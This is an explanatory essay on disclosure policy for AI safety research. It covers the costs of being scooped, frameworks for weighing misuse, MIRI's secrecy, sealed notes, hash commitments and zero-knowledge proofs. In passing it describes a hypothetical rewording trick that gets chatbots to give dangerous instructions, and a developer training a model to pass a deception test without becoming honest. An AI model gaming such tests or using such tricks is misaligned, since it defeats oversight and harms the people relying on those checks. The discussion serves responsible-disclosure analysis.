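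The 44% figure may not apply to AI laboratories. A second paper on a protein's structure adds little because there is only one right structure, while a second paper on a safety method can add more. But the biologists who published second had a dated deposit showing that they had finished independently, and a company that kept its result secret may have no such record.

### Racing and the quality of the work

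Fear of losing priority also changes how scientists work. A companion paper, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), used information available before each project began to predict how many citations a protein structure would attract. It then compared structures at the 90th and 10th percentiles of predicted citations. Scientists finished those at the 90th percentile over two months faster, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality measures describe how precise the experimental data are and how well the model fits them, so they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the paper.

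Hill and Stein tested whether structures of important proteins were worse only because those proteins are harder to solve. They looked at government-funded groups whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures and who cared less about priority. In these groups, quality fell less steeply as a protein's promise rose, which points to competition as the cause. In a separate survey experiment covering several fields, researchers said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks if they believed a project was very competitive. Later teams usually repaired the poor structures, but this typically took a new experiment. Hill and Stein put the total cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

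A delay can therefore be worth some lost credit if the team uses it to check the work. *Why reporting requires more than findings* similarly argues for separating discovery from disclosure, so that researchers have time to confirm an early finding and document their analysis. An embargo like the one at Google DeepMind has this benefit only if somebody keeps testing the paper's results during the delay. If the authors have moved on to another project, they risk another team publishing first without improving their own paper.

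### The chance that someone publishes first

Suppose that others would rediscover and publish the result at a constant rate of λ per month. Divide a delay of d months into N short intervals. In each one the chance that nobody publishes is about 1 − λd/N, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λd/N)^N. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λd). The chance that someone overtakes the laboratory is then

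P = 1 − e^(−λd).

The average wait for a rediscovery is 1/λ. If that wait is 12 months, a three-month delay carries a 22% chance of losing priority and a six-month delay 39%. Rates add across independent teams, so four teams that would each need 48 months on average pose the same risk as one that would need 12.

If publishing first is worth 1 and coming second loses a fraction q of that, the expected credit is 1 − qP. Hill and Stein found that the second paper gets 44% of the two papers' combined citations, which is 79% of what the winner gets, so q is 0.21. The table also shows the 50% loss they found after a long lag (q = 0.5) and a race in which the winner takes all the credit (q = 1).

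| Delay | Chance someone publishes first | Expected credit if second place loses 21% | If it loses 50% | If it loses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| 3 months | 22% | 95% | 89% | 78% |
| 6 months | 39% | 92% | 80% | 61% |
| 12 months | 63% | 87% | 68% | 37% |

The 21% column is probably the closest fit for a six-month embargo. If a rival publishes first during that time, its paper will have been out for a little over three months on average when the embargo ends. With a one-year embargo, the average gap is about seven months, close to the lag at which Hill and Stein's runners-up lost half their citations.

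A six-month delay might reduce the credit a laboratory could expect by 8%, even though the laboratory has a 39% chance of losing the race. People who believe the winner takes all the credit would put the reduction at 39%, and would be much more anxious to publish.

The 12-month average is only an illustration. If the 3% figure from the protein archive is the chance of a rival publication during a typical four-month wait, the average time to a rival publication was about 11 years. The 8% chance for the more promising projects implies about four years over the same wait. For some AI results, such as an obvious improvement to a popular training method, the average could easily be a few months.

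### When the rate changes

A constant rate implies that a team that has worked on the problem for 11 months is no more likely to finish next week than a team that started yesterday. This may be reasonable when success depends on a lucky idea, but it is wrong for a project with a predictable amount of work left. In a crowded field, several teams may have begun at the same time because a new model or data set made the problem solvable. The risk that a rival publishes first is then lower than the formula predicts early in a delay, and much higher later.

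Rumours raise the rate as well. A researcher who changes employer can help a competitor without revealing a method. Knowing which approaches failed, or that a certain question is worth asking, may be enough.

An announcement can have the same effect. Rivals learn from it that the result is possible, and their managers may give them more people and computing power to pursue it. If the rate varies over time, λd in the formula becomes the sum of the monthly rates. Suppose a laboratory announces its result two months into a six-month delay but withholds the method, and the rate of rediscovery then doubles from 1/12 to 1/6 per month. The sum is 2 × 1/12 + 4 × 1/6 = 0.83, and the chance that another team publishes the method first rises from 39% to 57%. The announcement may still earn the laboratory some credit for the result, if people believe it.

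The rate can also be close to zero. If a company discovers a dangerous tendency in a model that only its own staff can use, nobody outside can rediscover it in that model. The company can delay publishing for as long as it likes and lose almost no credit. Competition for priority, which pushes academics to publish, is therefore weakest for some of the safety findings that outsiders have most reason to want.

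A laboratory that delays publication is also less likely to lose credit if its rivals keep their work secret, because a rival that makes the same discovery and hides it does not take priority. If every large laboratory imposes an embargo, each is therefore less likely to lose credit because of its own embargo.

### Who bears the loss

A company that delays publication usually benefits, because it can use the method while competitors go without, but its researchers lose the credit. A senior scientist with a long list of papers can more easily wait six months than someone two years out of a doctorate, who may be looking for a job in that time with their best work missing from the application. The delay harms them even if nobody else publishes first.

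Losing a race to publish can also hurt a scientist's later work. Hill and Stein tracked the winners and losers of such races for five years, excluding the papers from the races themselves. Novices who had lost received 34% fewer citations to their subsequent papers than novices who had won, while for veterans the gap was 16%. The losing novices were also 12% less likely to publish anything further in the life sciences. These scientists had at least finished their projects, and most went on to publish them. A junior researcher whose employer never releases the paper could do worse, but Hill and Stein's data cannot show how much.

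Famous laboratories can also publish late and still get much of the credit. When a team with a strong reputation published before a lesser-known one, it took 65% of the pair's citations. When the lesser-known team published first, the famous team still took 54%. The quality of the structures did not explain this. If AI works the same way, a well-known company risks little by delaying a paper, while a small safety group that waits and loses to that company might keep about a third of the credit.

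A company can make up for some of the lost credit with pay or promotion. But an internal promotion is weak evidence for the next employer, who cannot read the work that earned it.

Heesen points out that withholding a result can help a scientist's direct competitors, who may get the credit she failed to claim. Besides the scientist, the delay hurts researchers working on neighbouring problems, who have to wait longer for a result they could have used.

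## Deciding whether to hold back a safety-relevant result

Losing credit mainly harms the researchers, but withholding or publishing a safety-relevant result can also harm people who had no part in the work. For example, a laboratory might find a way of rewording requests that gets most chatbots to give dangerous instructions they would normally refuse. Publishing the method would warn companies whose chatbots are vulnerable, but it would also reveal the method to people who want the instructions.

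The laboratory can work through six questions, in this order:

1. Who could misuse the result?
2. Who could use it to defend against that misuse?
3. Would the people who might misuse it find it anyway?
4. Can the defenders act on it in time?
5. Does it also help people build more capable AI?
6. What checking would secrecy prevent?

A laboratory can sometimes end its review early. If nobody could do serious harm with the result, and it wouldn't make AI more capable, keeping it secret makes nobody safer, so the laboratory should publish it.

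Questions 1 to 4 come from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, in which Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing AI research makes misuse more or less likely. In international relations, the offence-defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending, and they apply the idea to a piece of knowledge. They leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories, so a result that fails their test may still be worth publishing.

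### Who could use the result

A paper helps an attacker only if the attacker can understand it and has the resources to apply it. People with little skill can't use most research, and the most skilled may have worked out the result already. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone" between these groups, who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it.

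Different parts of the work help different people. A new insight mainly helps skilled teams that were already close to it. Code mainly helps less skilled people, since an expert could rebuild it from the paper. A trained model's weights help anyone who can't pay to train one. A laboratory that worries about amateurs can therefore publish the paper and withhold the code, but this would do little to stop a hostile government. In the chatbot example, anyone can paste in the exact wording, so the laboratory could withhold the wording and still explain in general terms why it works.

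Defenders also have to be able to use the result, and it has to tell them something new. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a company like Facebook employs many AI researchers and may well discover a problem on its platform before anyone warns it. A hospital that runs a downloaded model probably won't discover a problem with it before being warned.

Knowledge meant for defence can also help an attacker. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, along with a detector for them. When the team filtered out the articles the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. A public test for deceptive models could have the same weakness, because a developer could train a model until it passed without making it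 more honest.

Shevlane and Dafoe also advise researchers to judge a whole line of research, because a method that looks harmless in one paper may become dangerous after a few improvements. Research on image generation, for example, later helped people put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos.

### Whether attackers would find it anyway

Secrecy achieves little if attackers will soon make the same discovery, and even one who does may tell the others. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against thinking only about the most capable attackers. A government that spreads disinformation may employ people who could reproduce a new language model, while most wrongdoers have less talent and computing power.

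Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers considering misuse should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They think researchers should ignore the common argument that a rival laboratory will publish the same thing soon anyway, though the chance of this matters for credit. If ten laboratories make the same dangerous discovery and each publishes because it expects the other nine to, all ten publish, even if every one would have preferred that nobody did.

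The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, lists questions for researchers to consider before publishing, including how likely another group is to make the discovery, and how soon.

Shevlane and Dafoe's question is the right one for a profession writing a common rule, because the argument that "someone else will do it" would defeat any rule. But a laboratory that has to decide this month, without such a rule, also needs to know whether withholding its result will protect anybody. If a rival will publish the same trick in six weeks, the laboratory can use that time to warn the companies whose chatbots are vulnerable.

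### Whether defenders can act in time

AI researchers have borrowed many of their arguments for openness from computer security, including in the 2019 dispute over GPT-2. Those arguments work well for software. The maker of a program can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully fixes the flaw, and automatic updates install it on users' computers. Attackers may well have found the flaw on their own, because finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Publishing the flaw after the maker has had time to prepare a patch therefore helps defenders a lot and attackers only a little.

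In biology, by contrast, withholding a result can be the better choice. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still has no vaccine. Instructions for making such a virus would help an attacker but give defenders little they could use. If scientists could develop a treatment in a reasonable time, publishing might be better.

A fix may also exist but be slow to spread. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace the locks, one building at a time, with a system that had no master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. People in Blaze's field expect researchers to publish flaws, but locks can't be updated over the internet as software can.

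Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI often resembles the lock problem, because it exploits the way people live. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone. People rely on voices to recognise each other, and that habit is useful and hard to change. Software might detect the fake voice, but it would have to monitor calls and would sometimes flag genuine ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases. They reason from examples rather than counting cases, so the size of that fraction is unknown.

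The software comparison fits better when the weakness is in the model itself. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can add a filter or retrain the model, and every user gets the change at once. But nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The laboratory might therefore publish its trick soon after the chatbot companies have dealt with it, and wait much longer if the trick mainly works on downloaded models. Retraining is also less reliable than a software patch, because a slightly different wording may still work.

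The laboratory can warn defenders privately only if it knows who they are. If a flaw is in Microsoft's software, Microsoft can fix it. Realistic fake video, the Partnership on AI's example, deceives the human eye, which nobody can fix. The laboratory could tell researchers who work on detecting such video, but anyone can claim to be one, and asking around for the right people may reveal that the technique exists.

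### Safety research that makes AI more capable

A result that no criminal could use may still do harm if it speeds up AI before anyone knows how to control it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected greater openness to speed up AI progress only modestly. He worried more that it would narrow the gap between competitors, because more companies can build systems close to the best when everyone has the same algorithms.

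Bostrom imagines a developer that needs six more months to build and test its controls after the rest of an advanced system is ready. With a year's lead, it can wait without being overtaken. If its rivals are one month behind, a less careful company may take the lead while it waits. The developer has the same problem if its safeguards make the system much slower.

Openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" to him, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Openness may also prevent a small group from controlling advanced AI. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) likewise thought many people had good reason to fear that the power to create advanced AI would be concentrated, though she noted that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness.

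Bostrom's condition is hard to meet for a training method that also improves the product, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Evidence that a safety method fails usually meets the condition more easily, because it warns other developers without giving them much to build with. A laboratory can often publish the failure even when it has a reason to withhold its proposed fix.

His advice also depended on timing. He thought that if advanced AI was still far off, developers' ideas would probably spread before it arrived whether or not they were published early, so early openness would do little to tighten the race at the end. According to Chatham House, open-source approaches still seemed to be on the rise in 2017. Many companies now keep their methods secret by default, so they face this decision when they consider making an exception, as OpenAI did for its pretraining scores.

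### What outsiders might have caught

If an AI system is secret, outsiders can't help to make it safer or more powerful. Bostrom suggests that secrecy does more damage to safety work, because developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities. He offers this as speculation, but ordinary use does reveal that a system is bad at mathematics sooner than it reveals a rare dangerous failure.

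He allows an exception for a group that is unusually altruistic and careful about safety, which might do better alone because less conscientious outsiders could distract it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI alignment since long before most companies took an interest, probably fits this description as well as any group.

In November 2018, MIRI's executive director announced in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) that MIRI would share less of its research by default. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) confirms that this policy of "nondisclosure by default" covered its research overall. Such a policy requires someone to make a case for publishing a result, which reverses the default in most of science.

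MIRI was trying to clear up confusion about basic ideas, such as what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal. Soares wanted new foundations for optimisation, the search for solutions that score well on some measure. These would be an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments, and would lead to systems that people could understand from the start.

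According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the policy was meant to prevent misuse of sensitive work and other risks of spreading it. MIRI might have worried because Soares hoped that the new foundations would apply as broadly as gradient descent, so a success could have helped people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. He also believed that time was short and spent little of it writing papers.

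MIRI had earlier been cautious about releasing logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, recalled that the organization "tried paranoidly" to make sure it was safe to release. She noted that logical induction involved no practical engineering.

Soares admitted that people would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to support them. He also said he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns how an AI system could trust the successors it builds. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." People outside MIRI could not tell whether the solution worked until the paper appeared.

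In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, senior staff had become more pessimistic, according to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). Soares wrote that the research had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI announced in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was scaling the work back, and repeated in its 2024 strategy update that the research had largely failed.

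Outsiders could assess MIRI's aims, earlier papers and general reasoning, and MIRI eventually told them it thought the work had failed. But they couldn't tell whether the ideas were wrong or MIRI had given up too soon. Another team that wants new foundations for optimisation doesn't know which approaches MIRI tried, and may waste years repeating them. Outsiders also can't judge whether the work was ever dangerous enough to justify the secrecy.

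Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure. Speculative research often fails even when it is done openly, and MIRI was unusually frank about its failure. It also kept publishing some theoretical work, including two mathematical frameworks in 2020. But critics might have found the decisive problem sooner if MIRI had given them the technical details.

### A worked example

A rough calculation can help a laboratory weigh the loss of outside scrutiny against the risk of misuse. In this example, which uses invented figures, a new safety method has a 20% chance of having a serious flaw. If it does, the laboratory's own researchers find the flaw at a rate of 0.05 per month, while outsiders who can read about the method find it at a rate of 0.25 per month.

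The chance that nobody has found an existing flaw shrinks over time in the same way as the chance that no rival has published. After six months, the chance that the method has a flaw and nobody knows about it is

- 0.2 × e^(−0.05 × 6) = 14.8% if the method is secret
- 0.2 × e^(−(0.05 + 0.25) × 6) = 3.3% if the laboratory publishes it at the start.

If nobody reports a flaw within six months, a person who relies on the secret method should still think there is a 16% chance that it has one (0.148 ÷ (0.148 + 0.8)), only slightly below the original 20%. For the published method, the chance falls to 4%.

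Now suppose the laboratory starts using the method in its models after six months, and a flaw still unknown at that point would cause 100 units of harm. Publishing the method adds a 5% chance of misuse that also causes 100 units of harm, perhaps because the paper has to describe the attacks the method prevents. The laboratory could also show the method to a few trusted outsiders, who find flaws at a rate of 0.15 per month and add only a 1% chance of misuse through leaks.

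| Choice | Chance of an unknown flaw after six months | Expected harm from the flaw | Expected harm from misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the method secret | 14.8% | 14.8 | 0 | 14.8 |
| Show it to trusted outsiders | 6.0% | 6.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Publish it | 3.3% | 3.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 |

Publishing is much better than secrecy here, and private review is slightly better than publishing. Secrecy is the better choice only if publishing adds more than an 11.5% chance of misuse, or if the misuse would be at least 2.3 times as harmful as the flaw. Misuse could easily be that harmful if the method could help someone make a biological weapon.

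The answer also depends on how closely outsiders examine the result. If they find flaws at a rate below about 0.07 per month, secrecy is better than publication. A laboratory shouldn't assume a higher rate, because publishing a paper doesn't guarantee that anyone will test it.

The risk of waiting also depends on when the method is first used. If the laboratory uses it in its models from the first day, an unknown flaw can do harm throughout the six months. The models would then run with an unknown flaw for an average of 1.04 months if the method is secret and 0.56 months if it is public, so publication cuts the exposure by only about half. Waiting is safer if nobody will rely on the method for a year. Publishing after six months would then leave a 2.4% chance of an unknown flaw at the end of the year, compared with 0.5% if the laboratory had published immediately.

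The calculation assumes that whoever finds the flaw reports it and that the laboratory can then repair it. An attacker who finds it first may keep quiet and use it. The case for publishing is weaker when more of the people studying the method are attackers and when the flaw is harder to repair.

### Who should make the decision

If a company estimates these figures itself, it may prefer the ones that suit its business. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by researchers from several universities, OpenAI and other organisations, proposed that the field explore assessing risks before publishing research in areas of special concern. It also suggested arrangements for sharing research in ways that favour safety and security.

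Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work, including how much computing it took, and should routinely discuss its possible consequences. The amount of computing gives readers some idea of who could reproduce the work. Research leaders should review the consequences early in a project and praise people who point out risks. Conferences and journals should check that authors have thought about the consequences, and should set up a separate review for papers that might be too dangerous to publish in full.

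The review is separate partly because authors would soon learn to describe fewer risks if a conference rejected papers for describing them. The reviewers would come from several disciplines and could suggest redactions, a staged release or limits on who gets the code. A frank discussion of misuse can itself be an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, so authors might show the full discussion to the reviewers but cut parts of it from the published paper.

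The Partnership on AI acknowledges that such a review could create a false sense of security if people assume it catches every risk. It would also add to the workload of overburdened reviewers. The United States has an advisory board of this kind for biology, but its record is hard to interpret. In one case the board recommended redacting some research, then withdrew the recommendation after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody learned whether the scientists would have followed the original advice.

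Many AI researchers supported prepublication review, at least in 2019. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Some 59% agreed that research institutions should practise prepublication review, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat. In the question, prepublication review meant a strong norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing, so respondents could support it and still oppose withholding any results.

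Of the same researchers, 84% thought that authors must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. Most wanted authors to share code and data but would not insist on it. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industry researchers on these questions, although academics were more likely to respond. The survey took place before companies had commercial chatbots to protect, and opinions may have changed since.

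The Foundation for American Innovation's *Calibrating Openness in AI* also separates the parts of a release and argues that different kinds of openness serve different purposes. Open weights help a technology spread, while short, standard documentation lets people audit it.

An internal review has an obvious weakness, because the reviewers work for the company. The Partnership on AI warns that a business could adopt an overly restrictive policy to protect its intellectual property and present it as social responsibility. It suggests a pool of outside experts who could advise on difficult cases under nondisclosure agreements. It also asks researchers to consider, before they decide, what might make them regret publishing a year from now and what might make them regret not publishing. A company that wrote down its answers and showed them to the outside experts would find it harder to change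 its reasons later.

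## Recording priority without revealing the work

A laboratory that keeps a result secret may later need to prove that it had the result by a certain date. Its own files are weak evidence, because it can edit them and change their dates. The laboratory needs a record that other people can date now but can't read until later. Scientists have made such records for more than 400 years.

### Anagrams

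In 1610 Galileo looked at Saturn through his telescope and thought he saw three bodies where there should have been one. He wanted the credit without telling his rivals what he had seen, so that August he sent out a jumble of 37 letters, which The Irish Times' *Discovering methods to cleverly conceal* reproduces: smaismrmilmepoetaleumibunenugttauiras. In November he gave the solution, a Latin sentence meaning "I have observed the most distant planet to have a triple form", in PuzzCulture's translation. (The extra bodies were Saturn's rings, which his telescope was too weak to show clearly.)

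The astronomer Johannes Kepler had meanwhile solved the anagram differently, as a sentence in slightly odd Latin about two moons of Mars. It uses the same 37 letters, if one writes v as u. Galileo could therefore have used the anagram to claim either discovery. Mars does have two moons, though astronomers didn't find them until 1877.

The English scientist Robert Hooke used a simpler code for his law of springs. He printed the letters ceiiinosssttuv, which are those of *ut tensio, sic vis* in alphabetical order. Orzel explains that the Latin phrase means the force is proportional to the stretch. The code hid the law from people who didn't know what Hooke was working on, but a rival who already suspected the law could write down likely Latin phrases and check whether their letters matched.

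Mistakes in anagrams also caused trouble. The anagram about the calculus that Newton sent to Leibniz, in a letter that went through an intermediary, was missing a letter t. The Irish Times points out that if Newton had described the method openly in that letter, he would have had an unanswerable case for being first.

In *From ciphers to confidentiality*, Biagioli (2012) notes that the recipients of an anagram didn't need to understand the subject, because they only had to witness the date. Sending the anagram to more people made the date harder to dispute, but also made it more likely that someone would solve it.

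### Sealed notes

A sealed note avoids this problem because a trusted institution keeps the text where nobody can study it. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted such notes since the eighteenth century. According to Pour la Science (2013), people deposited more than 18,000 of them between 1735 and 2012.

Under the Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), an author can deposit a sealed note with the academy to establish the date of a discovery without publishing it. The academy writes the date and a serial number on the envelope, in a register and on a receipt for the author. The author can withdraw the note unopened, or ask the academy to open it after at least two years. Heirs can have it opened but can't withdraw it. After 100 years, the academy may open it without asking anyone.

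The best-known note came from Wolfgang Doeblin, a German-born mathematician serving as a French soldier. He studied random motion in his spare time during the winter of 1939–40 and posted the work to the academy in February 1940. That June, as German troops approached the village where he was hiding, he burned his papers and killed himself at the age of 25, according to Abakcus' *La lettre scellée du soldat Doblin*.

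According to Kahane's *L'affaire Doeblin* (2006), the historian Bernard Bru was preparing a conference for 1991 when he found a letter in which Doeblin mentioned the note. Doeblin's brother did not consent to its opening until 2000. The envelope held a school exercise book full of crossings-out, and Bru had to reconstruct the text before the academy published it that December.

According to MacTutor's *Wolfgang Doeblin*, the note contained a version of Itô's formula, a basic rule for calculating with quantities that change at random. The formula is named after Kiyosi Itô, who worked on it in the mid-1940s. The sealed note earned Doeblin recognition as a forerunner, but for 60 years nobody could correct his work or build on it, and mathematicians developed the subject without his help. Doeblin probably didn't intend this. The University of Potsdam's account suggests that he expected a short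 war and planned to finish the work afterwards, though whether he was also hiding it from competitors is speculation.

### How a cryptographic commitment works

A laboratory can now get the same protection without giving anyone the text. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits.

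To make a commitment, the laboratory follows these steps:

1. It writes the text, m, with the claim, the method, the evidence and the names of the people who did the work.
2. It has a computer draw a random number, r, of a fixed length such as 256 bits.
3. It joins the two and calculates the hash, c = H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by".
4. It publishes c and has an independent party record the date.
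5. When it is ready, it publishes r and m. Anyone can hash them and check that the result is c.

A good commitment is both hiding and binding. It is hiding if somebody who sees only c can't learn anything about m, and binding if the laboratory can't later produce a different text that gives the same c. Biagioli's notes include a common comparison with a safe. Alice locks a piece of paper in the safe and hands the safe to Bob, but keeps the key. Bob can't read the paper, and Alice can't change it.

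Galileo's anagram wasn't binding, as Kepler accidentally showed. With SHA-256, the best general method of finding two texts with the same hash takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. At a billion billion attempts per second, that would take about ten trillion years. Nobody has published a practical shortcut, though there is no proof that none exists.

The random number keeps the result hidden. Suppose the laboratory leaves it out and hashes a single sentence: "Removing documents about X from a model of size Y reduces deception by Z%." A rival who guesses the form of the sentence can try 100 subjects, 100 sizes and 100 percentages, and an ordinary laptop can hash all million combinations in seconds. If one of the hashes matches, the rival has the result. A competitor could have tested guesses about Hooke's law in the same way, but much more slowly.

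Because the random number r comes before the text, a rival who guesses the right sentence still gets no match without the right r. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷, far too many to try. The laboratory must keep r secret until it reveals the text, and must not lose it.

Anyone can copy a published hash and claim to have made it. Including names in the hashed text also protects against this kind of theft, because readers will see who wrote the text when the laboratory reveals it.

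The independent party in step 4 never has to see the text. A time-stamping service can sign the hash and the date, or the laboratory can print the hash in a newspaper or post it to a public mailing list that many people archive. This proves that the text existed by that date, but not how much earlier the laboratory made the discovery.

### Anthropic's public ledger

Anthropic already makes commitments on a large scale. It uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software and reports them privately to the maintainers, the people who look after each program. They get time to repair a flaw before Anthropic publishes the details. Until then, Anthropic (2026) lists a hash for each finding in a public ledger, so that people can later check the published details against it.

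The ledger uses SHA-3-512, which produces a hash twice as long as SHA-256's. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the hashed file, which has a fixed layout and includes the project, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. The public learns more as the finding moves through the process.

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainers | The hash and the commitment date |
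| After Anthropic sends its report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure period ends | Also the project, the type of flaw and the file behind the hash |
| If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it | The hash and the commitment date, struck through and marked as withdrawn |

Anthropic's policy is never to remove a hash from its list. If it corrects a report before revealing it, the new version gets a new hash and the old entry stays on the list, marked as withdrawn. This lets outsiders count the entries whose reports Anthropic never revealed.

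On 2 November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of 629 that they had patched. On 22 May the number disclosed was 1,596, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message by Coopersmith (2026) to a security mailing list. In November Anthropic lowered the total after finding that many of its reports duplicated others.

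The ledger's weak point is its "date committed", which comes from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic acknowledges that this date can be earlier than the date it calculated or first listed the hash. Suppose an entry has a commitment date of 1 June but first appeared on 1 July. If another researcher reported the same flaw on 15 June, the ledger alone can't show that Anthropic had it first. An outsider can rely only on the date of the earliest independent copy of the page that includes the hash. Anthropic could easily fix this by sending each day's new hashes to a time-stamping service.

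Anthropic's list of the file's contents also doesn't include a separate random number. This probably matters little for a long technical report, because a rival would have to guess every word of it. It would matter much more if a laboratory used the same format for short claims.

### How commitments fail

A technically perfect commitment still proves very little if the text is too vague. "We can reduce deception by changing the training data" would cover dozens of later discoveries. One of the French academy's notes shows a milder form of the problem. In 1901 Charles Bertolus proposed replacing the carbon filaments in light bulbs with metals such as tungsten, which can stand more heat. He was right, but Pour la Science points out that he didn't mention the main difficulty, which was making thin filaments from a metal as brittle as tungsten. The note proves that he had the idea, but not that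 he could make the lamp. A laboratory that wants credit for a method should commit to a text detailed enough for somebody else to carry it out.

A dishonest laboratory could also make many commitments and reveal only the one that turned out to be right. For example, if it were predicting whether each of ten safety methods would work, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. It could hash all of them, wait for the results and reveal only the correct set. Anyone who didn't know about the other 1,023 hashes would think the laboratory had predicted all ten results. Astronomers could do this on a small scale with anagrams because, according to the magazine cs4fn, those who turned out to be wrong could ignore the puzzles they had made.

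Making unopened commitments visible helps guard against someone committing to many claims and opening only the one that proves correct. The French academy accepts only two notes a year from each author, too few to cover every possibility. Anthropic's ledger has no such limit, but anyone can see how many entries remain closed. Neither rule stops somebody from making more commitments elsewhere under another name. A commitment therefore deserves more weight if the laboratory said at the start how many it would make and when it would open them all.

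Lost files are a more ordinary danger. A hash doesn't store the text, so a laboratory that loses either m or r can't prove anything. If Doeblin had left the academy only a hash and burned his papers, his mathematics would have been lost. Even a small change to the file, such as a word processor saving it in a new format, means it no longer matches the hash. The laboratory should keep exact copies in several places and make sure someone can still find them after the text's writers have left. For important safety work, it could also leave a sealed or encrypted copy with an outside institution, as Doeblin did.

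### Patents

A patent application gives an inventor an official date, and the patent office keeps the text. Most countries award the patent to the first person to file, and Biagioli notes that the United States adopted this rule in 2011. An inventor there can first file a provisional application, which the office neither examines nor publishes. It works much like a sealed note, except that the inventor must file a full application within a year to keep the earlier date.

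A sealed note or a hash can't replace a patent application. Under an 1844 French law, a sealed note opened after someone else had applied for a patent didn't establish an earlier claim. A laboratory that relies on a hash may persuade other scientists that it was first and still lose the patent.

Patents don't suit every kind of safety research. A new training method may qualify, but the discovery that an existing method fails is usually not an invention. A patent can't keep a dangerous method secret for good, because the application has to explain how the invention works and normally becomes public after 18 months. The patent's owner can also stop other developers from using a method that would make their models safer. Inventors have long worried about the patent office too, and Biagioli writes that they feared clerks might leak an application or claim the invention as their own.

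### Zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment hides everything until the laboratory opens it, so nobody else can tell before then whether it contains anything valuable. But a zero-knowledge proof lets a laboratory convince others that a statement is true without showing them the information that makes it true.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and outputs 5. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the program ran and produced this output, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

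Researchers at Google Quantum AI used such a proof in March 2026. They had found how a future quantum computer could break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and many other systems using fewer computing resources, and they wanted to warn people without giving attackers the method. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced that Google would publish the resources the attack needs and a proof of that figure, but withhold the circuits, the lists of operations the computer would carry out.

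Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit, runs it on about 9,000 random inputs, checks the answers and counts the resources it uses. The circuit performs the step that accounts for most of the attack's resource use. They committed to the circuit by publishing its SHA-256 hash. The program generated the test inputs from the circuit, so they couldn't pick inputs on which the circuit happened to work. They also published a proof that the secret circuit had passed.

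The exact number of inputs was 9,024. A circuit that gave a wrong answer once in 1,000 inputs would pass them all about once in 8,300 attempts. A dishonest laboratory might get such a circuit to pass by making trivial changes to it until it drew a set of inputs with no wrong answers. A circuit that was wrong once in 100 inputs would have less than a 1 in 10³⁹ chance of passing, which is too low for retrying to help. The test is good enough for Google's claim because the attack needs the circuit to work on most inputs, not all.

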